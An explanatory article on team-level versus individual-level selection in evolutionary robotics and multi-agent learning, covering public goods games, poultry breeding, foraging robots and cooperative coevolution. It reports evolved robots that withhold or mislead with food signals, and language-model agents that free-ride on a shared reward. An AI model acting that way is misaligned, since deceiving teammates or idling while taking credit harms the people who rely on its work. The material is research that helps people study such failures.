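# Team-level selection in population-based and evolutionary machine learning

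## What selecting a team means, and why members may cheat

In team-level selection, a trainer runs a whole team of agents on a task, gives the team one joint score, and uses that score to decide which agents to copy into the next round. In individual-level selection, the trainer copies agents according to their own scores, whatever team they were in. Engineers have applied both methods to robots, game-playing programs and, lately, teams of language models (the AI systems behind chatbots). Animal breeders have also tried both, and biologists have argued since the 1960s about how much selection between groups matters in nature.

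The choice between scoring agents and scoring teams matters because an agent can sometimes cheat, meaning it raises its own score at its team's expense. A procedure that copies the agents with the highest scores will then fill the population with cheats. Scoring teams instead often solves this problem, though how well it works depends a good deal on which agents share a team.

A team is any set of agents, programs or rules, called members, that act together and can receive a joint score. Fitness is the score that determines how often something gets copied into the next round.

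### Two ways of training

An evolutionary algorithm improves a population of candidates by repeatedly scoring, selecting, copying and varying them. In *Genetic Team Composition and Level of Selection in the Evolution of Cooperation*, Waibel, Keller and Floreano (2009) used a typical one to breed controllers for small robots. Each robot has a "genome", a string of bits that sets the connection strengths in its neural network. The algorithm runs the robots on a task, scores them, and picks parents at random, with each robot's chance proportional to its fitness. One time in twenty it splices two parents' strings together, and it flips each bit of the new string with a probability of 5%, so that offspring differ a little from their parents. The offspring replace the old population and the cycle starts again. Selection depends only on the score, so the useless parts of a high scorer's genome are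 passed on along with the useful ones.

Reinforcement learning changes an agent instead of replacing it. The agent repeatedly observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a number called a reward. Its policy, usually a neural network, turns observations into actions, and training adjusts that network so that actions that led to more reward than expected become more likely. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) studies the cooperative version, in which each team member sees only its own surroundings and picks only its own actions, but all members receive the same reward, computed from the team's result. It is debatable whether this counts as selection, since no agent has to be copied, but the shared reward plays much the same role as a team's fitness.

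### Four questions to ask

"The agents learn as a team" can describe procedures that have very different effects on cooperation. Four questions separate them.

1. What does the procedure score: each member, the whole team, or some blend of the two?
2. What does it copy or update?
3. How alike are the members of a team?
4. Does the team stay together from one round to the next?

The first two questions can have different answers. *Cooperation as well as learning* (2024), a short paper, simulates 1,024 agents in groups of four. Its program picks a group by the group's score, then copies one of its members at random, so a member that added nothing is as likely to be copied as one that did all the work. In a variant, the program still picks the group by its score, but any member that is fit in its own right becomes the parent.

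Teams differ in how alike their members are. The members of a clonal team share the same genes or network weights, while those of a mixed team are, on average, no more alike than random members of the population. Many teams, such as teams of siblings, fall in between. Waibel and colleagues point out that clones can still take on different jobs because they start in different places or learn different things, much as the cells of one body do.

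Whether a team stays together matters because a good team's score may depend on its particular combination of members. Copying the whole team preserves that combination, while returning the members to a common pool and drawing new teams preserves only the members.

### A pot of points

A small public goods game shows how much depends on the answers. Four members each hold 1 point. Each may keep it or put it into a pot, which the game doubles and splits equally among all four, whether or not they contributed. *Social semantics* (West, Griffin and Gardner, 2007) uses a general version with N members and a return of m points for each point contributed. Here N is 4 and m is 2.

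Each point a member contributes becomes two, and the member gets back a quarter of that, or half a point. A member who contributes a point therefore loses half a point whatever the others do, while the team as a whole gains one. The same conflict arises whenever the multiplier m is more than 1, so that the team gains, but less than the team size N, so that the contributor loses.

Suppose Team A has three contributors and one cheat, and Team B has one contributor and three cheats, so half of the eight members are contributors. Team A's pot of 3 doubles to 6, and each member gets 1.5. The cheat also kept its own point, so it ends with 2.5, and the team's total is 7. Team B's pot of 1 doubles to 2, and each member gets 0.5. The contributor ends with 0.5 and each cheat with 1.5, for a total of 5.

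If the trainer copies members in proportion to their own scores, contributors fall from 50% of the population to 41.7%, because they hold 5 of the 12 points. If the trainer instead copies whole teams in proportion to their total scores, team A makes up seven twelfths of the next round and team B five twelfths. Contributors are three quarters of team A and one quarter of team B, so their share of the population rises to 54.2%.

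Both numbers come from the same behaviour on the same task. In team A, contributors are 75% of the members but earn 64.3% of the points; in team B, they are 25% of the members and earn 10%. Cheats earn more each than contributors in both teams, but the team with fewer cheats earns more in total. Copying members by their own scores takes the cheats' lead within each team into account, while copying by team totals ignores it. Scientific American's *Individual versus Group in Natural Selection* quotes a rule of thumb for this from the biologists David Sloan Wilson and E. O. Wilson: "Selfishness beats altruism within groups. Altruistic groups beat selfish groups."

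The gain under team-level selection is modest, partly because team A's cheat gets copied along with its teammates. If the trainer kept copying these two teams whole, with no mutation and no exchange of members, team A would eventually take over and the share of contributors would level off at 75%, with one cheat in every team. Removing those remaining cheats requires new variation between teams.

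West and colleagues also work through a blend of the two rules, in which a member's fitness is its share of the team's points multiplied by the team's chance of surviving. Team B's lone contributor holds 10% of its team's points, while each member of a team made up entirely of cheats holds 25% of its own team's points. The contributor does better than those cheats if their team survives less than 40% as often as team B. Contributing can therefore benefit the contributor itself, if a weak team's failure harms all its members enough. West and colleagues would not call that altruism, since the contributor gains by it.

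### Clones and strangers

The same eight members can instead be sorted into two clonal teams, one of four contributors and one of four cheats. The contributors turn a pot of 4 points into 8 and end with 2 each. The cheats keep their points and end with 1 each. The team totals are 8 and 4, so contributors hold two thirds of all the points whether one counts by member or by team.

| Teams | Contributors at the start | After copying members by own score | After copying teams by total |
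|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed (A and B) | 50% | 41.7% | 54.2% |
| Clonal | 50% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

A cheat in a clonal team has nobody to exploit, because its teammates are copies of it. All the variation is between teams, so it makes no difference whether selection acts on individuals or on teams, although that choice determined the outcome for A and B.

With mixed teams, the trainer has to rely on differences that arise by chance. Suppose half of a large population are contributors and the trainer draws new teams of four at random each round. Some teams will get three contributors, some one, and a few four or none. On average this gives the same spread as between A and B, and copying by team totals again lifts contributors to 54.2%. With random teams of 100, though, nearly every team is close to half and half, so selection between teams has very little variation to act on. If the pot still doubles,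 the same rule lifts contributors only to 50.2%.

This is a familiar problem in biology. Powers, Penn and Watson (2012), in *The Efficacy of Group Selection is Increased by Coexistence Dynamics within Groups*, model it with individuals that form random groups, reproduce inside them for a while, and then return to a common pool from which new groups form. Selfish types outgrow cooperators inside every mixed group, but groups with more cooperators grow larger and send more individuals back to the pool. Cooperation spreads only if cooperators gain more from the differences between groups than they lose within them, and in the standard models that requires very small groups. The groups must also mix at the right time, because if they last too long, selfish types take over everywhere and all groups end up equally unproductive.

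Keeping a team together can help when the procedure copies the team whole, because a good combination survives, but it can hurt when members multiply inside the team according to their own success, because that gives cheats time to displace cooperators. Powers and colleagues found a way to relax the limit on group size. If cooperators and cheats settle into a stable mixture inside each group, the pool keeps enough of both for new groups to differ, and selection between groups has a measurable effect at much larger group sizes.

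By the 1960s, most biologists considered this weakness close to fatal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* describes it using Richard Dawkins's phrase "subversion from within", meaning that even where altruists help their group, its selfish members exploit them. Later models revived group selection in a more careful form, which West and colleagues argue is mathematically identical to kin selection, the process by which genes spread because they help relatives who carry the same genes. Having more of the variation lie between groups is equivalent to having members of a group be more closely related. Whether that settles the argument in biology or just renames it, an engineer training a team has options that don't exist in nature, such as cloning the team at will and ignoring members' own scores.

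### Muir's hens

Poultry breeders had that second freedom too. Hens in a shared cage peck and sometimes cannibalise each other. According to *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science*, the most productive hens are also the most aggressive, so breeding from the best individual layers can lower a flock's total output. These hens correspond to the cheats in the pot game.

In an experiment that began in 1982 with a line of White Leghorns, Muir selected whole cages of hens instead of individual birds (*Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, 1996). He housed each sire family, the offspring of one father, together in a cage and kept or rejected the family as a unit. Each cage held nine birds, according to the review *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects*. Annual mortality fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth, and annual eggs per hen housed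 rose from 91 to 237. Most of the improvement in survival came by the third generation, and Muir called this speed the most surprising finding.

Much of the gain in eggs came from hens staying alive. Average survival rose from 169 days to 348, and the rate of lay rose from 52% to 68%, or from about one egg every two days to two every three days. Egg weight did not change. Selection had reduced the damage hens did to one another without anyone having to measure pecking.

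Muir also kept an unselected line in single-bird cages, where no hen can attack another, and its mortality in the sixth generation was 9.1%. The selected hens therefore survived in shared cages about as well as unselected hens did alone. This is strong evidence, though an unselected line in shared cages would have strengthened it by ruling out the effect of other changes over the years.

Muir's cages held families, so his method combined team-level selection with likeness among members, and the result alone doesn't show how much each contributed. A later experiment with Japanese quail varied likeness directly. Muir, Bijma and Schinckel (2013), in *Multilevel selection with kin and non-kin groups, experimental results with Japanese quail*, selected birds for weight and survival by a method that took group performance into account, and housed them either with kin or in random groups. Weight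 rose by 1.30 g per round of breeding among kin and by 0.13 g in random groups, and mortality was 6.6% among kin and 8.5% in random groups. This is roughly what we would expect from the pot game. Selection can still work with random groups. The review of social genetic effects also describes Wade's experiments with flour beetles, in which selecting randomly formed groups for larger or smaller population size worked in both directions, while individual selection did not.

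*Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime*, a paper on rabbits, describes an earlier trial with two lines of quail. One line was bred only for the birds' own growth. Its weight did not improve, and deaths rose by 0.32 per hatch. The other line was bred using an index that also counted each bird's effect on its cage-mates, and it gained 0.52 g per hatch. This method went further than scoring the group because it estimated each bird's effect on the others, which is a kind of credit assignment (working out how much each member contributed to a joint result).

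### Cheating and laziness

A hen or a string of bits can cheat without intending to. In *Toward an evolutionary definition of cheating*, Ghoul, Griffin and West note the complaint that the word misleadingly suggests intent, but defend it as a description of an individual that behaves as if maximising something. A bit string cheats if it raises its carrier's score while lowering the team's.

A partner that contributes little is a cheat only if it gains from doing so and the other side loses. By this standard, a working group that reviewed dozens of ecological studies of species that cooperate with each other found plenty of poor partners but very little evidence of cheats, according to a news release from UC Santa Barbara.

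Poor partners also turn up in machine learning, where agents that train on a shared reward quite often end up doing next to nothing, even though they have nothing to gain by cheating. If every member of team A received the team's total as its reward, instead of keeping its own points, all four would receive 7 with one member holding back and 8 if that member contributed. The member that held back would therefore lower its own reward.

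Sunehag and colleagues call this the "lazy agent" problem, and explain it with a soccer team of two whose shared reward is the number of goals. One player happens to become the better scorer. The team usually does worse when the weaker player shoots, so that player learns to stop shooting and never gets the practice it needs to improve. Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2023), in *Discovering Causality for Efficient Cooperation in Multi-Agent Environments*, suggest a related cause, that a member may be unable to tell whether its own actions produced the team's reward.

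The training formula itself can also cause an agent to contribute little. In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied a pair of language-model agents, one that planned and one that carried out the reasoning. The second often returned blanks or copied the first, and they traced much of this to a term in the formula that favoured shorter exchanges. Both agents ran on the same network weights and shared the same final reward, so the idle agent does not seem to have been gaining at the other's expense.

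Cheating and poor training look the same from outside, and people confuse them. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists "Free-riding / lazy agent" as a single failure, in which one agent contributes negligibly but receives equal credit. This may be either problem. If members are individually penalized for effort, say for each step they take, a member can gain by idling, and the free rider is cheating. Without such a penalty, the free rider is probably just badly trained.

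One can tell the two cases apart by asking what would happen to the idle member's own score if it did its share and the others carried on as before. In the original pot game, team A's cheat would drop from 2.5 points to 2, so it is better off idle however well it learns. The trainer has to change what gets scored or who plays with whom. Under the shared reward, the same member would rise from 7 to 8. The incentive is already right in that case, and the trainer needs a better way to show the member that its contribution raised the score.

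## Foraging robots bred singly or as teams

Muir both scored hens by the cage and filled each cage with relatives. Waibel and colleagues separated these two changes using simulated robots. They bred clonal and mixed teams, each under individual-level and team-level selection, and tested all four combinations on three foraging tasks.

No combination of team makeup and selection level did best on every task. When the robots had to cooperate, clonal teams did best, and it made no significant difference whether the algorithm selected robots or teams. When each robot could work alone, mixed teams whose robots were selected individually did best. Mixed teams selected as teams came last or tied for last on every task, even when the robots had to cooperate.

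### Four ways to breed a team

All four algorithms use 100 teams of ten robots and splice and mutate genomes in the same way. They differ in how they pick the two parents and where they put the new genome.

| Teams | Selection | The two parents | Where the new genome goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clonal | Individual-level | Two robots, picked by their own scores | Into all ten members of a new team |
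| Clonal | Team-level | Two teams, picked by their members' total score | Into all ten members of a new team |
| Mixed | Individual-level | Two robots, picked by their own scores | Into one robot; each teammate gets new parents |
| Mixed | Team-level | One random member from each of two teams, picked by total score | Into one robot; each teammate gets new parents |

With mixed teams, the team-level algorithm uses single members of winning teams as parents instead of copying the whole team. It scatters their offspring across new teams, so a good combination of robots lasts only one generation. Floreano, Mitri and colleagues, who made the same comparison with simulated ants in *Evolution of Altruistic Robots*, chose this design because a mixed team that bred only within itself would soon become inbred and nearly clonal, which would have spoiled the comparison. That is a fair reason, but the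 experiments therefore test only one version of team-level selection on mixed teams, and probably not the most favourable one.

### Three foraging tasks

The robots are 2 cm wide and 4 cm tall. They roam a 50 cm square arena and earn points by pushing tokens to a strip along its one white wall. Each robot has two wheels, a few short-range infrared sensors and a simple camera. A neural network with 32 adjustable connections, each set by eight bits of the genome, turns the sensor readings into wheel speeds.

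1. In the solo task, the arena holds six small tokens. One robot can push a small token, and it earns 1 point for delivering it.
2. In the cooperative task, the arena holds four large tokens. A large token takes at least two robots to push, and it earns 1 point for every member of the team, including those that didn't help.
3. In the altruistic task, the arena holds six small tokens and four large ones, with the same pay as before.

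The third task has a milder form of the conflict in the pot game. A robot gets one point for delivering a small token and one point for helping with a large one, but the large token needs a partner and gives the same point to all of the robot's teammates. In a mixed team, those teammates are rivals for places in the next generation. A robot that sticks to small tokens while others push the large ones gets points from both and outscores them. For the team, though, a large token is worth ten times as much as a small one, and large tokens account for 40 of the 46 available points.

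Each team got ten three-minute trials per generation, starting from random positions. Waibel and colleagues ran every combination of task and algorithm twenty times, for 300 generations each, and then tested the best final team from every run in another 1,000 trials. They evolved the controllers in a simulator and transferred them to real robots.

### Working alone

On the solo task, mixed teams under individual-level selection scored close to the maximum and beat both kinds of clonal team. Waibel and colleagues suspected that the number of genomes each method tried mattered more than the selection method. With 100 teams, the mixed method tries 1,000 different genomes and the clonal method only 100. The clonal method tests each genome ten times as often, but the extra tests seemed to help less than the extra genomes.

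To check, they gave clonal teams one trial instead of ten and cut the mixed population from 1,000 robots to 100, so that both methods tried 100 genomes per generation and tested each one ten times. The advantage of the mixed teams disappeared. It is still a real advantage in practice, because the original mixed population held more genomes but needed no more simulation than the clonal teams. But it isn't evidence that scoring robots singly works better than scoring teams of clones.

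Mixed teams under team-level selection did worst with or without this correction, because the algorithm had no direct way to favour a good robot. Suppose the average robot delivers half a token per trial and one robot delivers a whole token. Under individual-level selection, that robot is twice as likely as the average robot to be picked as a parent. Under team-level selection, with nine average teammates, it raises the team's total from 5 to 5.5, so its chance of becoming a parent rises by only 10%, and its teammates' chances rise just as much. Luck and the quality of the teammates can easily outweigh a difference that small.

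In clonal teams, the level of selection made no significant difference on any of the three tasks. The algorithms pick parents by "roulette wheel" selection, in which each candidate's chance is proportional to its score. A team's chance equals the sum of its ten members' chances. Since all ten carry the same genome, that genome has the same chance whether the algorithm selects individuals or teams, even when the clones' own scores differ.

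### Tokens that need two robots

On the cooperative task, the best scores of clonal teams were up to 70% higher than those of mixed teams. The level of selection made no significant difference to mixed teams here, because every member of a team receives the same reward, so selecting individual robots is in effect team-level selection. Choosing a robot by its own score is equivalent to choosing a team by its total score and then taking a member at random, which is how the team-level algorithm works.

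Equalizing the number of genomes did not eliminate the gap this time. Waibel and colleagues therefore changed the scoring so that a large token earned 5 points for each of the two robots that carried it, instead of 1 point for each of the ten team members. The total was still 10, but each robot's score now reflected its own work. Mixed teams under individual-level selection then outperformed mixed teams under team-level selection, but still did worse than clonal teams.

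Poor credit assignment was therefore only part of the problem. Waibel and colleagues suggest that difficulty with coordination explains the rest. A clone only has to work with copies of itself, while a robot in a mixed team has to work with nine different partners, and its offspring will have nine others. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it directly, for instance by keeping mixed teams together for several generations.

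### Small tokens, large tokens and the change of pay

Clonal teams also scored highest on the altruistic task. The level of selection again made no difference to mixed teams' scores, but it did change which tokens they gathered. Under individual-level selection, mixed teams gathered most of the small tokens and very few of the large ones. The other three combinations of team type and selection level all gathered a larger share of the large tokens than of the small ones.

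Mixed teams under individual-level selection neglected large tokens because pushing them gave a robot no advantage over its teammates. Under team-level selection, outscoring a teammate brought no benefit, so mixed teams kept working on the large tokens. They were presumably not very good at it, since the algorithm was still poor at finding good robots.

The simulated ants behaved in much the same way. A small food item gave 1 point to the ant that carried it, while a large one gave 0.8 points to each of the 20 ants in the team. Floreano and colleagues counted an ant as altruistic if it ignored small items and worked only on large ones. In mixed teams under individual-level selection, such ants stayed below 10% of the population, while in the other three conditions they gradually took over. Mixed teams under team-level selection had many altruists but collected no more food than mixed teams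 under individual-level selection. Floreano and colleagues attribute this to the regrouping, which separated well-matched ants every generation.

The most informative experiment changed how the points for a large token were divided. Waibel and colleagues put mixed teams under individual-level selection in the arena with both kinds of token. For the first 300 generations, the two robots that carried a large token received 5 points each. Cooperation evolved, and the robots delivered a larger share of the large tokens than of the small ones. From generation 300 on, every member of the team received 1 point for a large token instead. The token was still worth 10 points in total, and the robots were as able to carry it as before.

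Cooperation rapidly collapsed. By generation 500 the robots delivered a smaller share of the large tokens than of the small ones. Robots that gathered small tokens kept that reward for themselves and also got an equal share of the reward for large tokens, so they now outscored their teammates and left more offspring. The team's score and the average robot's score both fell. The algorithm does not prevent this, because a robot's chance of being copied depends on its score relative to other robots' scores, even if all the scores are falling. Waibel and colleagues attributed the incompleteness of the collapse to the robots' simple networks, which could not reliably tell small tokens from large ones.

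The 300 generations before the collapse also show that individual-level selection can produce cooperation among unrelated robots if the robots that cooperate get the reward. But the experimenters could reward the carriers only because the simulator recorded which robots had pushed what. In many team tasks this information isn't available, so the engineer has to reward every robot or guess which ones contributed. Clonal teams avoid the problem, since it doesn't matter which of ten identical robots gets the credit.

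### Signalling food and poison

Robots can also help one another by sharing information. In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) crossed the same two factors in such a task. Ten robots looked for food in a 3-by-3-metre arena that also contained poison. Both sources glowed red, and a robot could tell them apart only at close range. It gained a point for every 50 milliseconds at the food and lost one for every 50 milliseconds at the poison.

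Each robot could also switch on a blue light that the others could see. Using the light carried no direct penalty, but attracting other robots to the food put the signaller at a disadvantage, because only eight of the ten robots could feed at once and they sometimes pushed each other away.

Floreano and colleagues bred the robots for 500 generations, twenty times in each of the four conditions, then repeated the experiment with the blue lights disabled to measure how much signalling helped. *Evolution of Altruistic Robots* reports that the lights improved performance by 7% to 17% in three of the four conditions.

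In clonal teams under team-level selection, two signalling codes evolved. In 12 of the 20 runs, robots lit up near the food and approached blue light. In the other eight, they lit up near the poison, and in seven of those they also avoided blue light. The food code scored higher, averaging about 260 against 197 for the poison code. Even so, no run switched from the poison code to the food code during the last 200 generations. A robot that changes its signals while the others keep their old responses causes confusion, so the team's performance would have to fall before it could improve. Team selection removed the conflict between robots, but evolution could still settle on the less effective code.

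The exception was mixed teams under individual-level selection, which evolved misleading signals. Robots tended to light up when they were far from the food, yet in 17 of the 20 runs they were attracted to blue light. Floreano and colleagues tested this attraction by placing a robot half a metre from a stationary one with its light on and recording whether the first robot moved closer. These teams did 4.7% worse than teams of the same kind with their lights disabled.

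The robots kept following blue light even when it was misleading. Floreano and colleagues suggest that this behavior began by accident. Early on, robots flashed at random, and because they gathered around the food, blue light was most common there, so approaching it was a good way to find food. Once most robots did so, a robot could reduce the crowd at the food by lighting up somewhere else.

*The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests* (Mitri, Floreano and Keller, 2009) tracks this process across generations. The blue light carried the most information about the food at generation 16. This information then fell sharply as robots stopped lighting up near the food, but it never reached zero. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of robots never lit up there, while 11.2% did so more than half the time. As the light became less informative, other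 robots responded to it less. A robot therefore lost less by revealing the food, which weakened the selection pressure to hide it.

The 2007 paper calls the robots' strategy deceptive, which is perhaps a little strong. Later evidence suggests that they mostly withheld information, and that blue light remained a weak clue to where the food was. It still counts as cheating, because a robot that keeps its light off at the food improves its own score at its team's expense.

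Other experiments had similar results. Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots*, found reliable signals among closely related robots and unreliable ones among unrelated robots. They also found that how often robots signal is a poor guide to how reliable the signals are, so an observer who counts signals could easily mistake a team that signals often for a cooperative one. In the simulations of *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, robots paired with clones evolved to help, while robots paired with strangers helped less often than they would have by chance. *Conflict of interest and signal interference lead to the breakdown of honest signaling* reports that signalling among bacteria bred at different levels of relatedness broke down as relatedness fell.

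### Between clones and strangers

Most real groups fall between clones and strangers. Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011) used robots to study that middle range in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*. Hamilton's rule, proposed by the biologist W. D. Hamilton in 1964, states that a helpful behaviour spreads when rb > c, where c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to those it helps, and r is their relatedness, from 0 for strangers to 1 for clones. Groups of eight robots collected food, and each robot's network also determined whether the robot kept the reward for an item or gave it to the other seven. The experimenters produced five levels of relatedness by mixing clones in different proportions, and tested each level with five ratios of cost to benefit. They bred 20 populations for each of the 25 combinations, all under individual-level selection.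 After 500 generations, robots shared most of their food wherever r was greater than c/b and very little wherever it was smaller. Where the two were equal, sharing stayed close to its starting level of 50%. The results fit the rule impressively well, though the experimenters had designed the rewards so that costs and benefits add up, as the rule assumes. The rule's other usual assumptions did not hold, since single mutations often had large effects and some changed both how much food a robot collected and how much it shared.

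### How the algorithm picks its winners

The finding that the level of selection doesn't matter in clonal teams depends on roulette-wheel selection. Many evolutionary algorithms instead use truncation, breeding only from the top scorers. Suppose all ten clones in one team score 5, while in another team two lucky clones score 9 and the other eight score 3. Team-level selection favors the first team, which has the higher total, 50 against 42. But if the algorithm breeds only from individual robots that score above 8, it selects the second team's genome.

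Waibel and colleagues were aware of this risk and repeated the experiment with the best 30% of the population as parents. They again found no significant difference between team-level and individual-level selection in clonal teams. Floreano and colleagues bred from the best 20% and found that clonal teams performed better under team-level selection when the blue lights were disabled. The two experiments differed in their tasks as well as their cut-offs, so it is hard to say which explains the different results. If an algorithm doesn't use roulette-wheel selection, scoring the whole team seems the safer choice even for clones.

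The selection rule matters in another way when members are only partly related. Lichocki, Floreano and Keller (2014), in *Selection methods regulate evolution of cooperation in digital evolution*, worked this out for pairs playing a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which a cooperator gives up some payoff so that its partner gains more. The table shows their results when the partner gains three times what the cooperator gives up. In it, r is the extra probability, beyond chance, that a player's partner behaves as the player does.

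| Selection rule | Cooperators can invade a population of cheats if r is above | Cheats can invade a population of cooperators if r is below |
|---|---|---|
| Roulette wheel | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Chance proportional to rank | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Equal chances for the top 20% | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Equal chances for the top 80% | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Under the 20% rule, each selected player leaves five offspring on average. In a population of cheats, the only cooperators selected are those that meet each other, because they outscore nearly everyone else. Cooperators therefore increase if more than one in five of them meets another cooperator. But cheats can also invade a population of cooperators unless r is above 0.8, so the two types coexist across a wide middle range.

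The size of the benefit matters only under the roulette wheel, because the other rules in the table depend only on the order of the scores. Under those rules, an engineer can't make cooperation spread by raising the bonus for it unless the higher bonus changes that order. Under all four rules, cooperators can invade when partners are clones but not when they are unrelated.

### Where clones may not be enough

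Most of these robot experiments come from a few collaborators in Lausanne, who tended to reuse the same kinds of robot and task. Winfield (2024), in *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, describes the foraging robots as an abstract model of social animals in general, and thinks this doesn't make them less valuable. For an engineer, the choice of tasks is a bigger limitation. Waibel and colleagues recommend clonal teams as the safe choice when it's hard to tell how much cooperation a task will need, but only if the task doesn't reward specialisation, because they tested none that did. The same caution probably applies to teams of language models that run on one set of weights, since these teams are also clonal.

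Clones can divide up the work, but one genome then has to encode every job. A mixed team can have a different genome for each job, but only if the right specialists end up together, and the algorithms here assigned robots to new teams at random each generation. One solution is to breed a separate population for each role and draw one team member from each, but the engineer then has to choose the roles in advance, which, as Waibel and colleagues point out, means solving part of the problem by hand.

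## Separate populations scored by the team they form

Cooperative coevolution breeds a separate population for each role in a team. *Large Scale Empirical Analysis of Cooperative Coevolution* (Luke, Sullivan and Abidi, 2011) gives the example of a soccer team, with one population each of attackers, midfielders, defenders and goalkeepers. The algorithm puts a goalkeeper into a team with players from the other populations and gives it the team's score. Selection then compares it only with other goalkeepers, so a player never competes with its teammates for a place in the next generation.

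Mitchell Potter and Kenneth De Jong introduced the method in 1994 to maximise mathematical functions, using one population for each variable. Because members are scored by their team's performance, they gain very little from behaviour that harms the team. The method's main weakness is that it can favour members that do tolerably with almost any partner over members that would be excellent with the right one.

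### One round of the algorithm

DEAP's *Cooperative Coevolution*, a tutorial for an evolutionary software library, follows Potter and De Jong's design.

1. The program fills each population with random candidates and picks one from each as its representative. Since no candidate has a score yet, it picks these at random.
2. It takes the first population and alters its candidates by mutation and splicing.
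3. It joins each candidate to the representatives of all the other populations, runs that team, and gives the candidate the team's score.
4. It uses these scores to select within the population, and notes the best candidate as the next representative.
5. It does the same for every other population. Then all the new representatives take over and the next round begins.

Suppose each of the four places in the pot game is filled from a separate population. A candidate that puts its point into the pot raises the team's total by one, whatever its partners do. A rival for the same place that keeps its point plays with the same three representatives, so it scores one point lower. Contributors therefore spread in all four populations. Cheats did well under individual-level selection because they outscored their own teammates, but outscoring teammates gives them no advantage here.

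Fixed partners also make it easier to identify good members, which was difficult in mixed robot teams under team-level selection. In cooperative coevolution, every rival for a role plays with the same representatives, so apart from luck during the trial, one rival outscores another only by being better.

Testing each robot separately with fixed partners requires more trials. A thousand robots in teams of ten need a thousand trials this way, but only a hundred if each robot takes the score of the team it happens to be in.

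### Roles that nobody designed

In *Cooperative Coevolution* (2000), Potter and De Jong tried to let the roles emerge instead of choosing them in advance. Their test task was to find a small set of 64-bit strings that together resemble a much larger set of target strings. The targets contained hidden patterns. In one version, some targets began with 32 ones, others ended with 32 ones, and the remaining bits were random.

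Komosinski's *Cooperative and competitive coevolution* gives the scoring rule. For each target, the program finds the string in the set that matches it in the most places, and the set's score is the average of these best matches.

A small example shows how this rule rewards a division of labour. Suppose there are two targets, 1111 and 0000. The string 1111 matches the first in four places and the second in none, so it scores an average of 2. A second population supplies its partner. Another copy of 1111 would leave the team's score at 2, while 0001 would raise it to 3.5 and 0000 to 4. Selection in the second population therefore favours strings that match the target the first string misses.

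The program also adjusted the number of populations. It added a population of random strings when the best score stopped improving, and deleted any population that contributed too little. It measured a population's contribution by scoring the set with and without that population's string, which is a simple form of credit assignment and a direct check for lazy members. In the run that Komosinski shows, the program added populations at generations 22, 63 and 138. From generation 176 on, it kept adding populations and then deleting them, presumably because new populations could add little to the score.

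Potter and De Jong concluded that pressure to raise the joint score was enough to produce a suitable number of parts, each covering its own share of the targets. But their task was easier than some, because its scoring rule credits each target to a single best string. The strings therefore hardly interfere with one another, whereas two robots pushing the same token can.

They followed it with a case study in which neural networks had to separate two classes of points that are hard to tell apart. Potter and De Jong's earlier paper, *Evolving Neural Networks with Collaborative Species*, had reported better solutions in fewer trials with coevolution than without it, though it called the work preliminary.

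### Predators with separate jobs

Yong and Miikkulainen, in *Cooperative Coevolution of Multi-Agent Systems*, applied the idea to moving agents that have to coordinate. Three predators hunt one prey on a 100-by-100 grid whose opposite edges join up. The prey runs as fast as they do and always heads directly away from the nearest one. All three predators start in the same corner, so they can't catch the prey by chasing it as a pack, and at least one has to go round the other way.

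Each of the three predators had its own neural network with ten hidden neurons, and each of the thirty neurons came from its own population of 100. In every cycle, the program assembled 1,000 teams from randomly drawn neurons, so each neuron took part in about ten teams. It ran each team six times and gave the team's average score to all thirty neurons. The score depended on whether the team caught the prey and how close the predators ended up to it, and did not separate each predator's contribution.

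These teams learned the task much better than a single network that controlled all three predators. Surprisingly, predators that could see only the prey did better than predators that could also see one another. Yong and Miikkulainen explain that each predator settled into its own role and could rely on the others to play theirs, so it didn't need to watch them.

That may well be right, but the methods also differed in how many connection weights had to be evolved. In the single network, each hidden neuron had 33 connections, for 18 inputs and 15 outputs. In the network of a predator that sees only the prey, each hidden neuron had seven, for two inputs and five outputs. Evolving 210 weights is generally easier than evolving 990, whether or not the predators divide up the work. Yong and Miikkulainen also ran each method only five times.

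Separate populations are not always faster, even when a problem splits into independent parts. Jansen and Wiegand (2003) proved this in *Exploring the Explorative Advantage of the Cooperative Coevolutionary (1+1) EA*. They studied a very simple algorithm that mutates a single string of bits and keeps the new string if it is at least as good. On functions in which every bit adds its own fixed amount to the score, dividing the string into separately evolving parts brought no real gain in speed, however many parts there were.

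Dividing the string can help because it lets the algorithm try larger changes in one part without damaging the rest. The undivided algorithm changes about one bit in the whole string at a time, while the divided one changes about one bit in the active part and leaves the other parts unchanged. Jansen and Wiegand constructed functions on which this makes an enormous difference.

### The climbing game

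A small game illustrates a less obvious drawback of scoring a part by its team. One population supplies a row of a table, another supplies a column, and the team's score is the number where they cross. Both parts receive that score, so neither population can gain at the other's expense.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Average | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.3 | 11 |
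| Row 2 | −30 | 7 | 6 | −5.7 | 7 |
| Row 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1.7 | 5 |

The best team is row 1 with column 1, which scores 11. But if the algorithm scores each row by its average result with random partners, and all three columns are equally common, row 1 comes last because it loses 30 points when paired with column 2. Row 3 wins, although it belongs to none of the highest-scoring teams. Researchers call this problem relative overgeneralisation, in which parts that suit many mediocre partners beat the parts of the best team. *Cooperative Coevolution and Univariate Estimation of Distribution Algorithms* (Vo, Panait and Luke, 2009) credits Paul Wiegand with identifying the problem and describes the winners as jacks-of-all-trades.

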